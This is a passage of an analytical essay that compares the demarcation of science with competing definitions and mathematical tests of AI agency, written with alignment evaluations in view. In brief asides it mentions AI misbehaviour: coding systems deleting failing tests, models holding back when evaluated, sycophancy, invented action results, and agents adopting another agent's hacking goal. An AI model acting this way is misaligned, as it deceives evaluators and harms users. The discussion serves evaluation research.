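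The agreement is enough for some purposes. A science teacher can leave astrology out of the syllabus without waiting for a definition, and Fernandez-Beanato needs only agreed cases to set his cut-offs. But the agreed cases are mostly old ones that researchers have had decades or centuries to examine, and courts and funding committees have to decide different ones. People can also agree on a verdict for different reasons, and so may disagree about a new case. If a run of good trials found that homeopathy worked, someone who had rejected it because earlier trials showed no effect would change their mind, while someone who had rejected it because it conflicts with chemistry would suspect the new trials.

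With AI agents there is less agreement to build on, since computer scientists, by Russell's account, count even a chatbot as an agent.

### Hansson's definition

Sven Ove Hansson, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, thinks a definition with necessary and sufficient conditions is possible after all. In his version a statement is pseudoscientific if it meets three conditions:

1. It concerns something that the sciences, in a broad sense that includes the humanities, can investigate.
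2. It is so unreliable that nobody can trust it at all.
3. It belongs to a doctrine whose main supporters try to present it as the most reliable knowledge on its subject.

The last condition separates pseudoscience from ordinary bad science. Hansson imagines a biochemist who mistakenly concludes from one experiment that a certain protein is essential to muscle contraction. If she does sloppy experiments on many subjects, she is a bad scientist. If she keeps running sloppy experiments and always concludes that the protein has a role that other scientists reject, she is promoting a doctrine, and her work has become pseudoscience.

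Most of the difficulty is now in applying the second condition, because Hansson deliberately leaves out of his definition any method for finding out whether a claim is reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, nobody can fully apply the definition without criteria from each discipline. *Demarcating, defining, and diagnosing pseudoscience* (Hansson, 2025) compares it to the definition of a bacterial disease. Most people know what a bacterial disease is, but even a specialist may struggle to tell whether a particular patient has one. Hansson argues that philosophers can define pseudoscience, but chemists should diagnose it in chemistry.

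Hansson blames the word "demarcation" for obscuring this division of labour. The word comes from geography, where it now usually means putting up physical markers along a border so that anyone can see which country they are in. Philosophers came to expect the same of science and looked for tests, such as Popper's, that they could apply without scientific knowledge. The word also suggests a sharp line, but Hansson expects difficult borderline cases and calls Laudan's demand for a precise criterion unreasonable. Editors distinguish well-written from badly written texts every day, although there is no sharp line between those either.

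A definition can give necessary and sufficient conditions and still be vague. Being "so unreliable that nobody can trust it" is a matter of degree, so a definition that includes this condition is vague too. Laudan demanded a complete set of conditions that were also precise enough to settle every case, but a definition can meet one of these requirements without the other. Hansson's meets only the first, while the any-seven-of-ten rule gives a definite answer without naming any feature that every science must have.

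Relying on experts for the diagnosis raises an old problem, which the Internet Encyclopedia traces to Plato's *Charmides*. Socrates argues there that only a physician can tell a real physician from a quack. Everyone else then has to know which experts to ask, and quacks also claim to be experts. Homeopaths, for example, have their own peer-reviewed journal, *Homeopathy*, from a major academic publisher. Hansson's best reply is probably that specialists in chemistry and physiology can also check homeopathy, because its claims concern their fields too.

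### Different lines for different purposes

*Pluralism and the Problems of Demarcation*, a philosophical essay, argues that there are many problems of demarcation and that they need different answers, whereas the views discussed so far all seek one account of science, whether sharp or graded. People ask whether a theory, a person, a method or a community is scientific, and the answers can differ. For example, Edzard Ernst and his colleagues were doing science when they tested alternative medicines with the methods of epidemiology, whatever we think of the medicines.

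The purpose also matters, even when the question is the same. Judges usually want well-confirmed science, because someone may lose a case over it. A research council must consider untested ideas, because its science funding is meant for testing them. A physicist's new theory of everything would probably not count as science in a courtroom until other physicists had confirmed it, but it could qualify for a grant straight away. School boards have limited curriculum time and teach beginners, so they have reason to favour theories that are simple, broad and well established.

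Sartenaer (2024), in *A Contextualist Solution to the Demarcation Problem*, reaches a related view from the theory of knowledge. "The Earth is spherical" is true enough in everyday conversation but false at a geophysics conference, where the difference between a sphere and an irregular ellipsoid matters. He thinks the truth of a claim to know something also depends on context, and that science is a context with especially strict standards.

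If each purpose can have its own line, people may draw it wherever suits them. David Resnik's version of pluralism partly guards against this. He lets practical consequences influence the decision but keeps a core of testability, empirical support, progress and the ability to solve problems. The pluralist essay drops the core, arguing that each of these criteria is irrelevant in some context. Plenty of real research never confirms anything, for example. Without a core, a pluralist has to defend every line separately, by showing that it serves its stated purpose and that the purpose is good. This takes more work than applying a general definition and makes it harder to reuse a line for another purpose.

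### Daubert and the middle of the scale

Fasce objects that graded accounts are of little help to people who have to make decisions. They don't tell a funding agency, for example, how close to the pseudoscience end a project must be before the agency turns it down. He adds that if a criterion leaves room for personal judgement, people can use it to justify contradictory decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia replies that most cases are clear, and that in the rest an agency has to use its judgement and accept that it will sometimes be wrong. This is accurate, but an applicant whose project falls in the middle may want to know in advance what the agency will look at.

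American judges have used a graded list of criteria to decide whether a jury may hear scientific testimony since 1993, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about whether a morning sickness drug had caused two families' children to be born with defects. Until then, many courts had followed *Frye v. United States* (1923), which required that scientists generally accept the method. In *Daubert*, the Court told judges to consider several factors: whether the theory can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, the technique's error rate and the standards controlling its use, and whether it is generally accepted. The Court gave these factors no weights and made none of them decisive.

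Two careful judges can apply a list like this and reach opposite rulings. Suppose a chemist offers a new blood test with a low error rate that no journal has published. One judge admits it because it rarely goes wrong. Another excludes it because no independent scientist has checked how the chemist measured the error rate. Both have followed *Daubert*, yet their rulings contradict each other in the way Fasce describes. A single criterion would not necessarily prevent this. Under *Frye*, a judge still had to decide which scientists' acceptance counted and how many of them had to accept a method before its acceptance was general.

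The pluralist essay argues that *Daubert*'s choice of factors could be better. It says that criteria used in practice may be vague or unsuited to their context, and that the list omits whether others can repeat a result, which matters a good deal in court. Resnik and Kevin Elliott argue that a judge does not need a sharp line around science, and only has to decide whether a particular study is "good enough" to admit. Committees that approve drugs face a similar question. The outcome is still yes or no, because the jury either hears the witness or does not, but judges decide case by case and give reasons that a higher court can review.

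### Kitzmiller and the new name

In 2005 parents in Dover, Pennsylvania, went to court over their school board's policy on intelligent design, which required that pupils hear a statement referring them to the textbook *Of Pandas and People*. Early drafts of the book, which became evidence in *Kitzmiller v. Dover*, were about creation. The text switched to "intelligent design" soon after the US Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that states could not require schools to teach creation science. The court in *Kitzmiller* found that the revised text replaced "creation" and related words about 150 times but kept the same definition.

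If the law had banned a doctrine by name, renaming it would have been enough to get round the ban. A list of features is harder to evade by renaming. The book made the same claims on the same evidence as before, so it would have received the same score. But people can also change the features, and they will start with the easiest. Supporters of pseudosciences already hold conferences and found journals, which the historian Naomi Oreskes calls "facsimile science". Homeopaths, for example, have peer-reviewed journals, so they would gain points on any scale that counts having one.

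An AI developer could rename its agent an "assistant", but that wouldn't change the system's score on a list of features. If the list counts how long a system runs without a person, however, the developer could lower the score without changing the work the system does, by splitting one long run into several short ones that the scaffold starts automatically.

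## Definitions that give a yes-or-no answer

A list of features does not show how many a system needs to count as an agent. Several computer scientists and philosophers have tried to settle this with a fixed set of conditions. The best-known definition is in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which counts as an agent whatever we can view as sensing its surroundings and using effectors, such as a robot's arm, to act on them.

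### Agents and ordinary programs

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, point out that Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent, as something that perceives and acts on its environment, could cover every program. If the environment is whatever supplies the input and receives the output, even a program that reads a number and prints its square counts as an agent. Russell and Norvig probably would not have minded, since they describe the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems" and say they do not mean it to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

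Franklin and Graesser wanted to separate agents from other programs. They looked for something that people, animals, robots and some software share but that a payroll program, their standard example of a non-agent, lacks. On their definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it will sense later. "Its own agenda" includes goals that a designer put there, so the phrase excludes less than it seems to. The payroll program fails because the wages it calculates do not normally affect the data it reads next, and because it runs once and then stops until somebody calls it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects words while the user types might pass.

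A thermostat also meets Franklin and Graesser's definition, because it switches the heating on and so changes the temperature it senses next. They accepted this, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". They thought their class of agents was too large to be very useful and expected people to narrow it for particular purposes, for example to agents that learn.

Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings had proposed a stricter definition in 1995. As *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) explains, it requires agents to act autonomously and flexibly, which means responding to changes, taking the initiative in pursuing goals, and interacting with others. A thermostat never takes the initiative, so it doesn't qualify. The requirement to interact with others is harder to apply. Franklin and Graesser wondered whether a payroll program with a graphical interface and a very primitive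 communication language met this requirement.

### Minimal agency

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) object that most definitions use words such as "action" and "goal" without explaining them. They propose three conditions that they consider both necessary and sufficient for agency.

The first is individuality, which means the system has to mark itself off from its surroundings. A living cell does this by making and repairing its own membrane, whereas a gas stays together only because somebody put it in a container. If an observer had to decide where the system ended, the observer would be another agent whose own boundary needed explaining, and so on without end.

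The system must also be the active source of its interaction with the environment, a condition that Barandiaran and colleagues call interactional asymmetry. A kitten that its mother is keeping warm benefits from the interaction but isn't the source of it. The source is not always whatever supplies the energy, since a gliding bird steers with tiny movements while the wind carries it. Statistics may not identify it either, because a diver and someone who has fallen off a cliff drop through the air in much the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues look instead at what changes the conditions of the interaction. In simplified form, with S for the state of the system and E for the state of the environment, they write:

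dS/dt = F(S, E)
dE/dt = G(S, E)
Δp = H(S), during certain periods

The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. In the third, the system changes p, which stands for some of the conditions that govern both sides. The diver's leg muscles change p at the edge of the cliff, when they end the contact with the ground and gravity takes over.

The remaining condition, normativity, requires the system to act according to its own norms or goals. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the patient's body but serve no goal, so they are not actions. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. It can succeed or fail, and the standard of success comes from what it needs to stay alive rather than from a designer.

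Robots usually do not meet these conditions. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, people call a robot an agent because its parts move as a unit, or because its designer judges its performance by some useful standard. *Transforming Agency* (2024) applies the conditions to ChatGPT and finds that it does not meet them, even with extensions that let it act. The conditions do not permanently rule out artificial agents. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that they do not mention being alive.

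### Two recent minimums

In 2025 Michael Bommarito, Jillian Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz proposed a much lower minimum. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) use it in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, a scheme for rating the risks of companies' AI systems. A system has minimal agency if it pursues an objective, receives information from its environment and can affect that environment. To count as a full "agentic system", it must also work in repeated cycles, adapt to feedback and have a defined stopping condition. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) had used nearly the same minimum of perception, action and goal-directedness, and called it "very weak" because any goal would satisfy it.

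Liu and colleagues further weaken the requirement that an agent act on its environment. They say that a knowledge assistant, a system that finds and summarises information, might not do this, so their scheme can leave out the question about action and award minimal agency for the other two properties. This makes the scheme easier to use, but it means that action is no longer a necessary condition for agency.

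*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) sets a higher minimum. An agent must change its environment in a meaningful, lasting and observable way. It must plan and act over several steps to pursue goals that adapt to circumstances. It must also maintain an updated record of its environment's state, and this record must persist between interactions. Bent then uses further scales, including autonomy and learning, to grade the systems that meet this minimum.

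These requirements exclude simple chatbots and image classifiers. Bent also excludes static expert systems, which reach decisions from fixed rules, partly because they do not learn. But learning is not among the three requirements, and Bent counts a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent even though it "cannot improve its performance over time". Bent's other reason, that expert systems do not act on their environment, is a better one for excluding them.

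### The same seven cases

The table applies each definition to a thermostat, a payroll program, the Go-playing system AlphaGo and the four set-ups of one language model: chat, search, approval and unattended. "Depends" means that someone has to interpret the definition before it gives an answer. The Bommarito column uses the lower minimum, including the requirement to act.

| Case | Russell and Norvig | Franklin and Graesser | Wooldridge and Jennings | Barandiaran and colleagues | Bommarito and colleagues | Bent |
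|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Payroll program | Yes | No | No | No | Depends | No |
| AlphaGo | Yes | Depends | Depends | No | Yes | Depends |
| Chat | Yes | No | No | No | Depends | No |
| Search | Yes | Yes | Depends | No | Depends | No |
| Approval | Yes | Depends | Depends | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unattended | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main problem | Admits every program | Admits a thermostat | Initiative is hard to judge | Excludes even the clear case | Unclear what counts as action | Unclear what counts as meaningful impact |

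The definitions' disagreements about search and approval matter more for alignment evaluations than their even split on the thermostat, since nobody proposes to run these evaluations on thermostats. The search set-up fails Bent's definition because reading web pages doesn't change them, but it can still do harm, for instance by putting a user's private information into a search query. The approval set-up passes because Bent's minimum does not require autonomy. Franklin and Graesser, by contrast, say that an agent needs nobody else to interpret and use its output. It is debatable whether approving a command counts as using the output.

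AlphaGo is a difficult case for a similar reason. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, a person placed the stones for it. If software had passed its moves to an online board instead, AlphaGo would have easily met Franklin and Graesser's definition, although its play would have been the same. Franklin and Graesser accept this kind of result because they consider a system an agent only relative to an environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in the dark. AlphaGo also raises a difficulty for Bent, who requires goals that adapt and rules out "fixed optimization targets". AlphaGo plans many moves ahead, but its only goal is to win at Go. If that disqualifies it, a vacuum cleaner whose only goal is to clean the floor should probably fail too.

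Bent calls language models with tools "a significant edge case". They qualify as agents if they have a genuine effect on their environment, keep clear records of its state and show goal-directed behaviour "beyond simple pattern matching". The unattended set-up seems to meet these conditions, but the last is open to dispute, because people who agree about everything a model does still disagree about whether it is matching patterns. Bent also accepts that two systems of similar design can fall on different sides of the threshold because of details of how developers built and deployed them. An evaluator would therefore have to examine each system before deciding whether it was an agent.

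### Beliefs, desires and useful descriptions

Some of the disagreement is about whether an agent needs a mind. Donald Davidson held that an action is something a person does for a reason, and that a reason consists of a desire and a belief. For example, someone flips a switch because they want light and believe the switch will turn it on. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) describes this kind of account as the standard theory of agency. On this theory, the unattended system is an agent only if it has something like beliefs and desires and they cause what it does. Wooldridge and Jennings allowed for both views by describing a weaker notion of agency and a stronger one that adds knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

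Daniel Dennett asked whether treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires helps us predict what it will do. Nobody could predict AlphaGo's next move by reading its parameters, but an opponent who assumes it wants to win can expect a strong reply. We can also say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, but we can predict its behavior just as well from a description of its switch. Dennett saw no sharp line between simple devices like thermostats and systems that really represent the world. His approach explains why AlphaGo seems more like an agent than a thermostat does, but it does not provide a yes-or-no test.

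Wissuchek and Zschech side with the view that does not require mental states, because AI systems visibly behave like agents and the standard theory has trouble accounting for that. They combine three criteria from Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders (interactivity, autonomy and adaptability) with normativity, taken from Barandiaran and colleagues, but they change what normativity means. Barandiaran and colleagues require the norm to be the system's own, so an observer's judgement that the system is doing well is not enough. Wissuchek and Zschech accept behaviour that aims at objectives set by users. They conclude that systems built on large models meet all four criteria more fully than other kinds of AI, while *Transforming Agency* reaches the opposite conclusion using the original conditions.

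In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung treats acting for reasons as one of several dimensions of agency, so neither having it nor lacking it is decisive. A system that lacks it can still have a good deal of agency in other respects.

Evaluators can choose which systems to test without settling this dispute. A coding system that deletes a failing test does the same damage whether or not it wants anything. Interpreting the results can be harder. When a system does badly, an evaluator may need to know whether it was unable to do the task or held back, and "held back" sounds like a claim about what the system wanted. Following Dennett's approach, the evaluator could change what the system stands to gain from doing badly and see whether its performance changes. This test gives evidence about the system's behaviour but doesn't show that it has desires in Davidson's sense.

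### Whether the vagueness does any harm

Bent argues that loose use of "agent" damages research and will eventually damage policy. For example, two papers from the same prominent AI conference both call their systems agents. One describes a hierarchy of language models that make medical decisions, and the other describes systems that learn to play hide and seek by trial and error. Benchmark makers also have different, often unstated, ideas of what an agent is, so their tests measure different things under one name. Bent thinks this makes research on agents harder to reproduce.

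The argument about reproducibility is weaker than it looks, since Bent does not point to any experiment that someone failed to repeat because of the word "agent". Someone repeating the hide-and-seek study needs the code and the training settings, and can ignore what the system was called. Bent's argument about comparison is stronger. Two benchmark scores for "agents" may not be comparable, and a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell. But Bent's remedy is for researchers to state which dimensions of agency they are studying and to what degree, and they can do that without agreeing on a minimum for calling a system an agent.

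Research has also got a long way without a definition of "agent", as biology has without one of "species". Wooldridge and Jennings did not think the lack of a definition was necessarily a problem, though they warned that "agent" might become a "noise term" if nobody discussed it. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* recounts that by the late 1990s the idea of an agent was central to AI and had produced whole subfields, including the study of multi-agent systems. Bent acknowledges that the term has been ambiguous for over 50 years and considers the objection that stricter boundaries could stifle creativity and exclude valuable research, but answers that the word is now so broad that it hinders more than it helps.

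Usage may be settling without a formal standard. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, reports that he no longer feels he has to define the word in conversation. He defines an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, also requires a loop, in which the system revises its behaviour as its observations change. This excludes single calls to a model and fixed scripts. But other definitions remain in use. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) collects several from industry, including Nathan Lambert's remark that people were using the term for anything that interacts with the world while producing its output.

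Willison's definition is clear enough for engineers talking to each other. It would be less useful to evaluators, because the search, approval and unattended set-ups all run tools in a loop and so would all get the same label.

Bent's worry about policy is harder to dismiss. Researchers can each explain what they mean by an agent, but a company has to obey a regulation even if it disagrees with the definition. Bent reports that a nonprofit group's terms "agenticity" and "agentiality" have already reached policy writers. Agenticity is the ability to achieve complex goals with little supervision, and agentiality is the degree to which a system has authority to represent its user. A very capable system can have the user's bank password but no permission to spend anything, so a rule based on agenticity would cover different systems from a rule based on agentiality.

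### How the definitions answer Laudan

Laudan wanted a criterion to fit the clear cases and to identify a difference that matters. Russell and Norvig's definition does neither, and Barandiaran and colleagues' definition would exempt every system that evaluators now want to test. That makes their theory a poor guide to which AI systems need testing, though it is not a fault in a theory of what makes living things agents. Franklin and Graesser's definition is relevant to alignment because when a system's actions change what it senses next, one mistake can lead to another, and a test of single answers may not reveal this. Bent's requirement of a lasting effect on the environment is also relevant because it concerns the damage a system can do. These two definitions classify the chat and unattended set-ups correctly, but they disagree about search.

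Laudan also asked whether the conditions were necessary, sufficient or both. If Bent's requirements are necessary, they would exempt a chatbot as sycophantic as GPT-4o was in April 2025. They may not be sufficient either. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, doubts that any list of components can be. He argues that a system with memory, tools, planning and goals may still not behave as an agent, because that depends on how the parts work together. His own minimum has five elements, including perception and feedback, and a system that lacks any of them is not an agent. But each element need only be present "at least in part", so someone still has to decide how much is enough.

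The yes-or-no answer may also make little difference to an evaluation's result. Liu and colleagues ask users to classify their system with Bommarito's six properties, but they base the final risk rating on the system's level of autonomy and on 12 scores, which cover things like whether its actions are reversible and how sensitive its data are. The classification does not directly affect the rating. In their worked examples, a system that calls outside tools and a system that makes purchases both have all six properties and count as fully agentic. The tool-using system receives a high risk rating, mainly because it reaches third-party services and has several routes by which data could leak, while the purchasing system receives a medium one.

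## Mathematical tests for agency

Most of the definitions so far require someone to judge whether a system has goals or takes the initiative. Since 2018 several groups, many of them with members at Google DeepMind, have tried to replace that judgement with a calculation. Their methods use observations of a system to produce a probability, a score or a label. Several build on Dennett's view that attributing goals to a system helps to predict its behaviour.

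### Goals against rules

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of explaining a system's behaviour. One is a goal, such as "get to the blue balloon". The other is a rule that leads straight from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". They call a system an agent if goals explain it better and a device if rules do. The input is a record of what the system observed and did. Bayes' rule then turns the probability of that behaviour under each explanation into a probability for the explanation itself. If agent and device are equally likely at the start, the formula is:

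P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | goal) / [P(behaviour | goal) + P(behaviour | rule)]

Suppose the observed behaviour has a probability of 0.02 if the system is pursuing the goal and 0.005 if it is following the best rule anyone has thought of. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely would put the probability that the system is an agent at 0.02 / 0.025 = 0.8. If someone then thinks of a better rule, which also gives the behaviour a probability of 0.02, the answer falls to 0.02 / 0.04 = 0.5, even though the system's behaviour hasn't changed. An observer who kept the old rule but started out thinking that only one system in five was an agent would also get 0.5.

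Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They allowed four goals, one for each balloon, and about 10¹⁴ rules, each of which picks the next move from the last move and whatever is in front of the triangle. They averaged over all the goals and all the rules instead of choosing the best of each. When the triangle ran in circles, the probability that it was an agent was close to 0. When it went straight to a balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the goals as under the rules, so the probability that it was an agent was close to 1. This probability was also close to 1 when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

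Two other paths were less straightforward. The calculation gave a triangle that moved at random a 0.92 probability of being a device, although the rules predicted its moves almost as badly as the goals did. The calculation allows only these two explanations, so it favours the less bad one even when a system fits neither. Another triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It clearly counted as an agent if its goal could change along the way, but the rules explained its path far better if it had to keep one goal throughout.

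The result also depends on how much weight simple explanations get. In the most general version of the method, every extra bit in the description of a rule halves its weight. This puts a thermostat on a "knife edge", because its goal and its rule are about equally short. AlphaGo's goal is far shorter than its list of parameters, so the method classifies it as an agent. A language model working unattended on a program would probably count as one for the same reason. But an evaluator who can run the model already has a rule that predicts its output almost perfectly, and can classify the model as an agent only by penalising that rule for its length. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer. They also note that if slow rules lose weight as well as long ones, everything may look like an agent, and they suggest doubling the penalty on long goals to compensate.

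### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method uses only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for reducing the flow of water, so that goal fits its behaviour very well. But the rock would sit there just the same if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy (their way of choosing actions) if their actions had different effects.

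In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so one time in four the mouse slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. The researchers then put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If it switches to choosing left, it passes the test.

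The input is a set of experiments. Researchers list the variables, change how one of them works while holding the others fixed, and see what responds. Further experiments separate goals from means. If the researchers hand out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse should stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. If the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, it should stop adjusting altogether. The output is a diagram that labels each variable as a decision, a goal or neither, so this test gives a yes-or-no answer.

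A thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. The designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say much the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The training process adapts to its environment and is an agent, but the finished policy usually isn't, because it no longer changes. This is a problem for evaluators, who normally have only the finished system to test.

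The method can still correct a safety analysis. Earlier researchers had judged a content recommender safe because it aimed for clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than the user's actual clicks, and so seemed to have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues note that if the model was built from past data about users, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model's predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy. By their test, the recommender would then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

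The diagram is guaranteed to be correct only under strong assumptions, including that every agent always chooses what is best for its goals. The procedure can make errors even when agents are ideal. It merges a person and a robot into one agent if they share exactly the same goal, so it could not distinguish a perfectly loyal assistant from its user. It can also miss an agent whose choices affect its own goal only through another agent's decisions.

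### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) identifies another problem with Kenton's procedure. The procedure needs separate variables for how things work, such as how slippery the ice is, but there is no rule for when to include them. The same mouse counts as an agent only if the diagram includes them. MacDermott and colleagues also thought that Dennett's view called for treating agency as a matter of degree. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), scores how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than chance does.

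To calculate it, they pick out the system's decisions and a candidate goal. For each level of success at that goal, they work out the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. They then find which of these behaviours best predicts what the system really did. In slightly simplified notation:

MEG = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(D | observations) − log(1/n) ) ]

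Here π′ is one of those behaviours, D is a decision and n is the number of options. The sum covers all the decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

Take a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives each move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8:

Prediction from the goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
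Prediction from chance: ln 0.5 = −0.69
MEG = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that chooses at random with equal probability scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's location.

When the goal is unknown, the calculation searches a class of goals for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tested the known-goal and unknown-goal versions in a small grid where wind sometimes blows the system towards a cliff. A system that made one move in ten at random scored 2.4 for the goal the environment rewarded and 26.1 when the calculation searched for a goal. For systems that behaved perfectly, enlarging the target from one square to three lowered the known-goal score from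 37.8 to 16.8, because more ways of moving would have succeeded by luck. The unknown-goal score stayed between 32 and 36, because these systems always went to the nearest target squares, so those squares looked like their only goal.

The choice of variables matters most for language models. Any system that always responds in the same way to the same input gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing its own output. An evaluator therefore has to score a chatbot on something its text affects, such as whether the user buys a product, rather than on the text itself. If the system has a goal that the evaluator didn't think to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, so it would be a poor reason to exempt a system from testing. The calculation may also be impractical for large problems, and two nearly identical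 systems can get very different scores if one early choice takes them into different situations.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively". They imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. The mouse's MEG score is 0, which they find unsatisfying because 0 is also the highest possible score in that grid. But 0 seems to be the right score, because the mouse's behaviour can't affect whether it gets cheese and so can't be evidence of whether it is pursuing cheese.

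Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or not to be hungry, and in a grid with one piece of cheese all three goals lead to the same moves. A coding system that makes every test pass may be aiming at working software or only at passing tests. Evaluators can distinguish these goals by giving it a task where a program could pass the tests without working, but they have to think of the alternative goal first.

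Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid. Each mouse's best move then depends on what the other will do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Interactions between AI agents are no longer unusual. *Math for AI safety* (2026) recounts a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face from another AI agent.

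### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, apply the distinction between capability and propensity to the pursuit of goals. They compare a model's performance with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

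A goal-directedness (GD) score of 0 means the model did no better than chance, and 1 means it made full use of its abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, and full use of its abilities would give 17 cm. If it builds a 16 cm tower, then GD = (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that is bad at stacking blocks can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

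The difficult part is finding out what a model would achieve if it used its full ability. Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and tested each one separately. In the tower task, the model could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but every measurement was slightly wrong. They first asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower with errors of that size. In another task, the model had to divide blocks between two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it had to build those towers while 20% of its actions went wrong and passages from Wikipedia interrupted it at random. A fourth task combined all of these demands.

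The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most did not make full use of their abilities, even when tasks involved no more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a given set of towers but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them, which lowered its score.

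The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score depends on the model as well as the task. In one test, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it, but even with encouragement the model performed well below its predicted ability.

The method assumes that a model tries harder, relative to its ability, on the small tasks than on the large one. If it holds back on both, the estimate of its ability will be too low and its score too high. This is a serious weakness for alignment evaluations, because evaluators often worry that a system is hiding what it can do. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers may take few measurements because it is pursuing brevity. Everitt and colleagues did not test models with scaffolds beyond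 the basic exchange of actions and results, and they left out reasoning models, which often invented the results of their actions.

A successor, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also looks inside the model. It tested how well GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, found its way through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model's moves got worse as the grids became larger and more maze-like, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. In one version, the model had to fetch a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it.

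Behaviour alone doesn't show whether the key was one of the model's goals, whether the model represented the key as necessary, or whether it had lost track of the target. Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small programs that read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the target, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. If a move is wrong on the real grid but right on the model's map, the error seems to lie in the map, so the move isn't evidence against the model having the goal. However, the probes need access to the model's internals, and these results come from one small model that could see the whole grid.

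### Agency relative to a frame

All these results depend on choices made before the calculation starts. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if researchers leave the cheese out of the diagram, the mouse's position gets labelled as its goal. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency in general depends on such choices, which they collectively call a "reference frame". They argue this for each of four properties, taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency.

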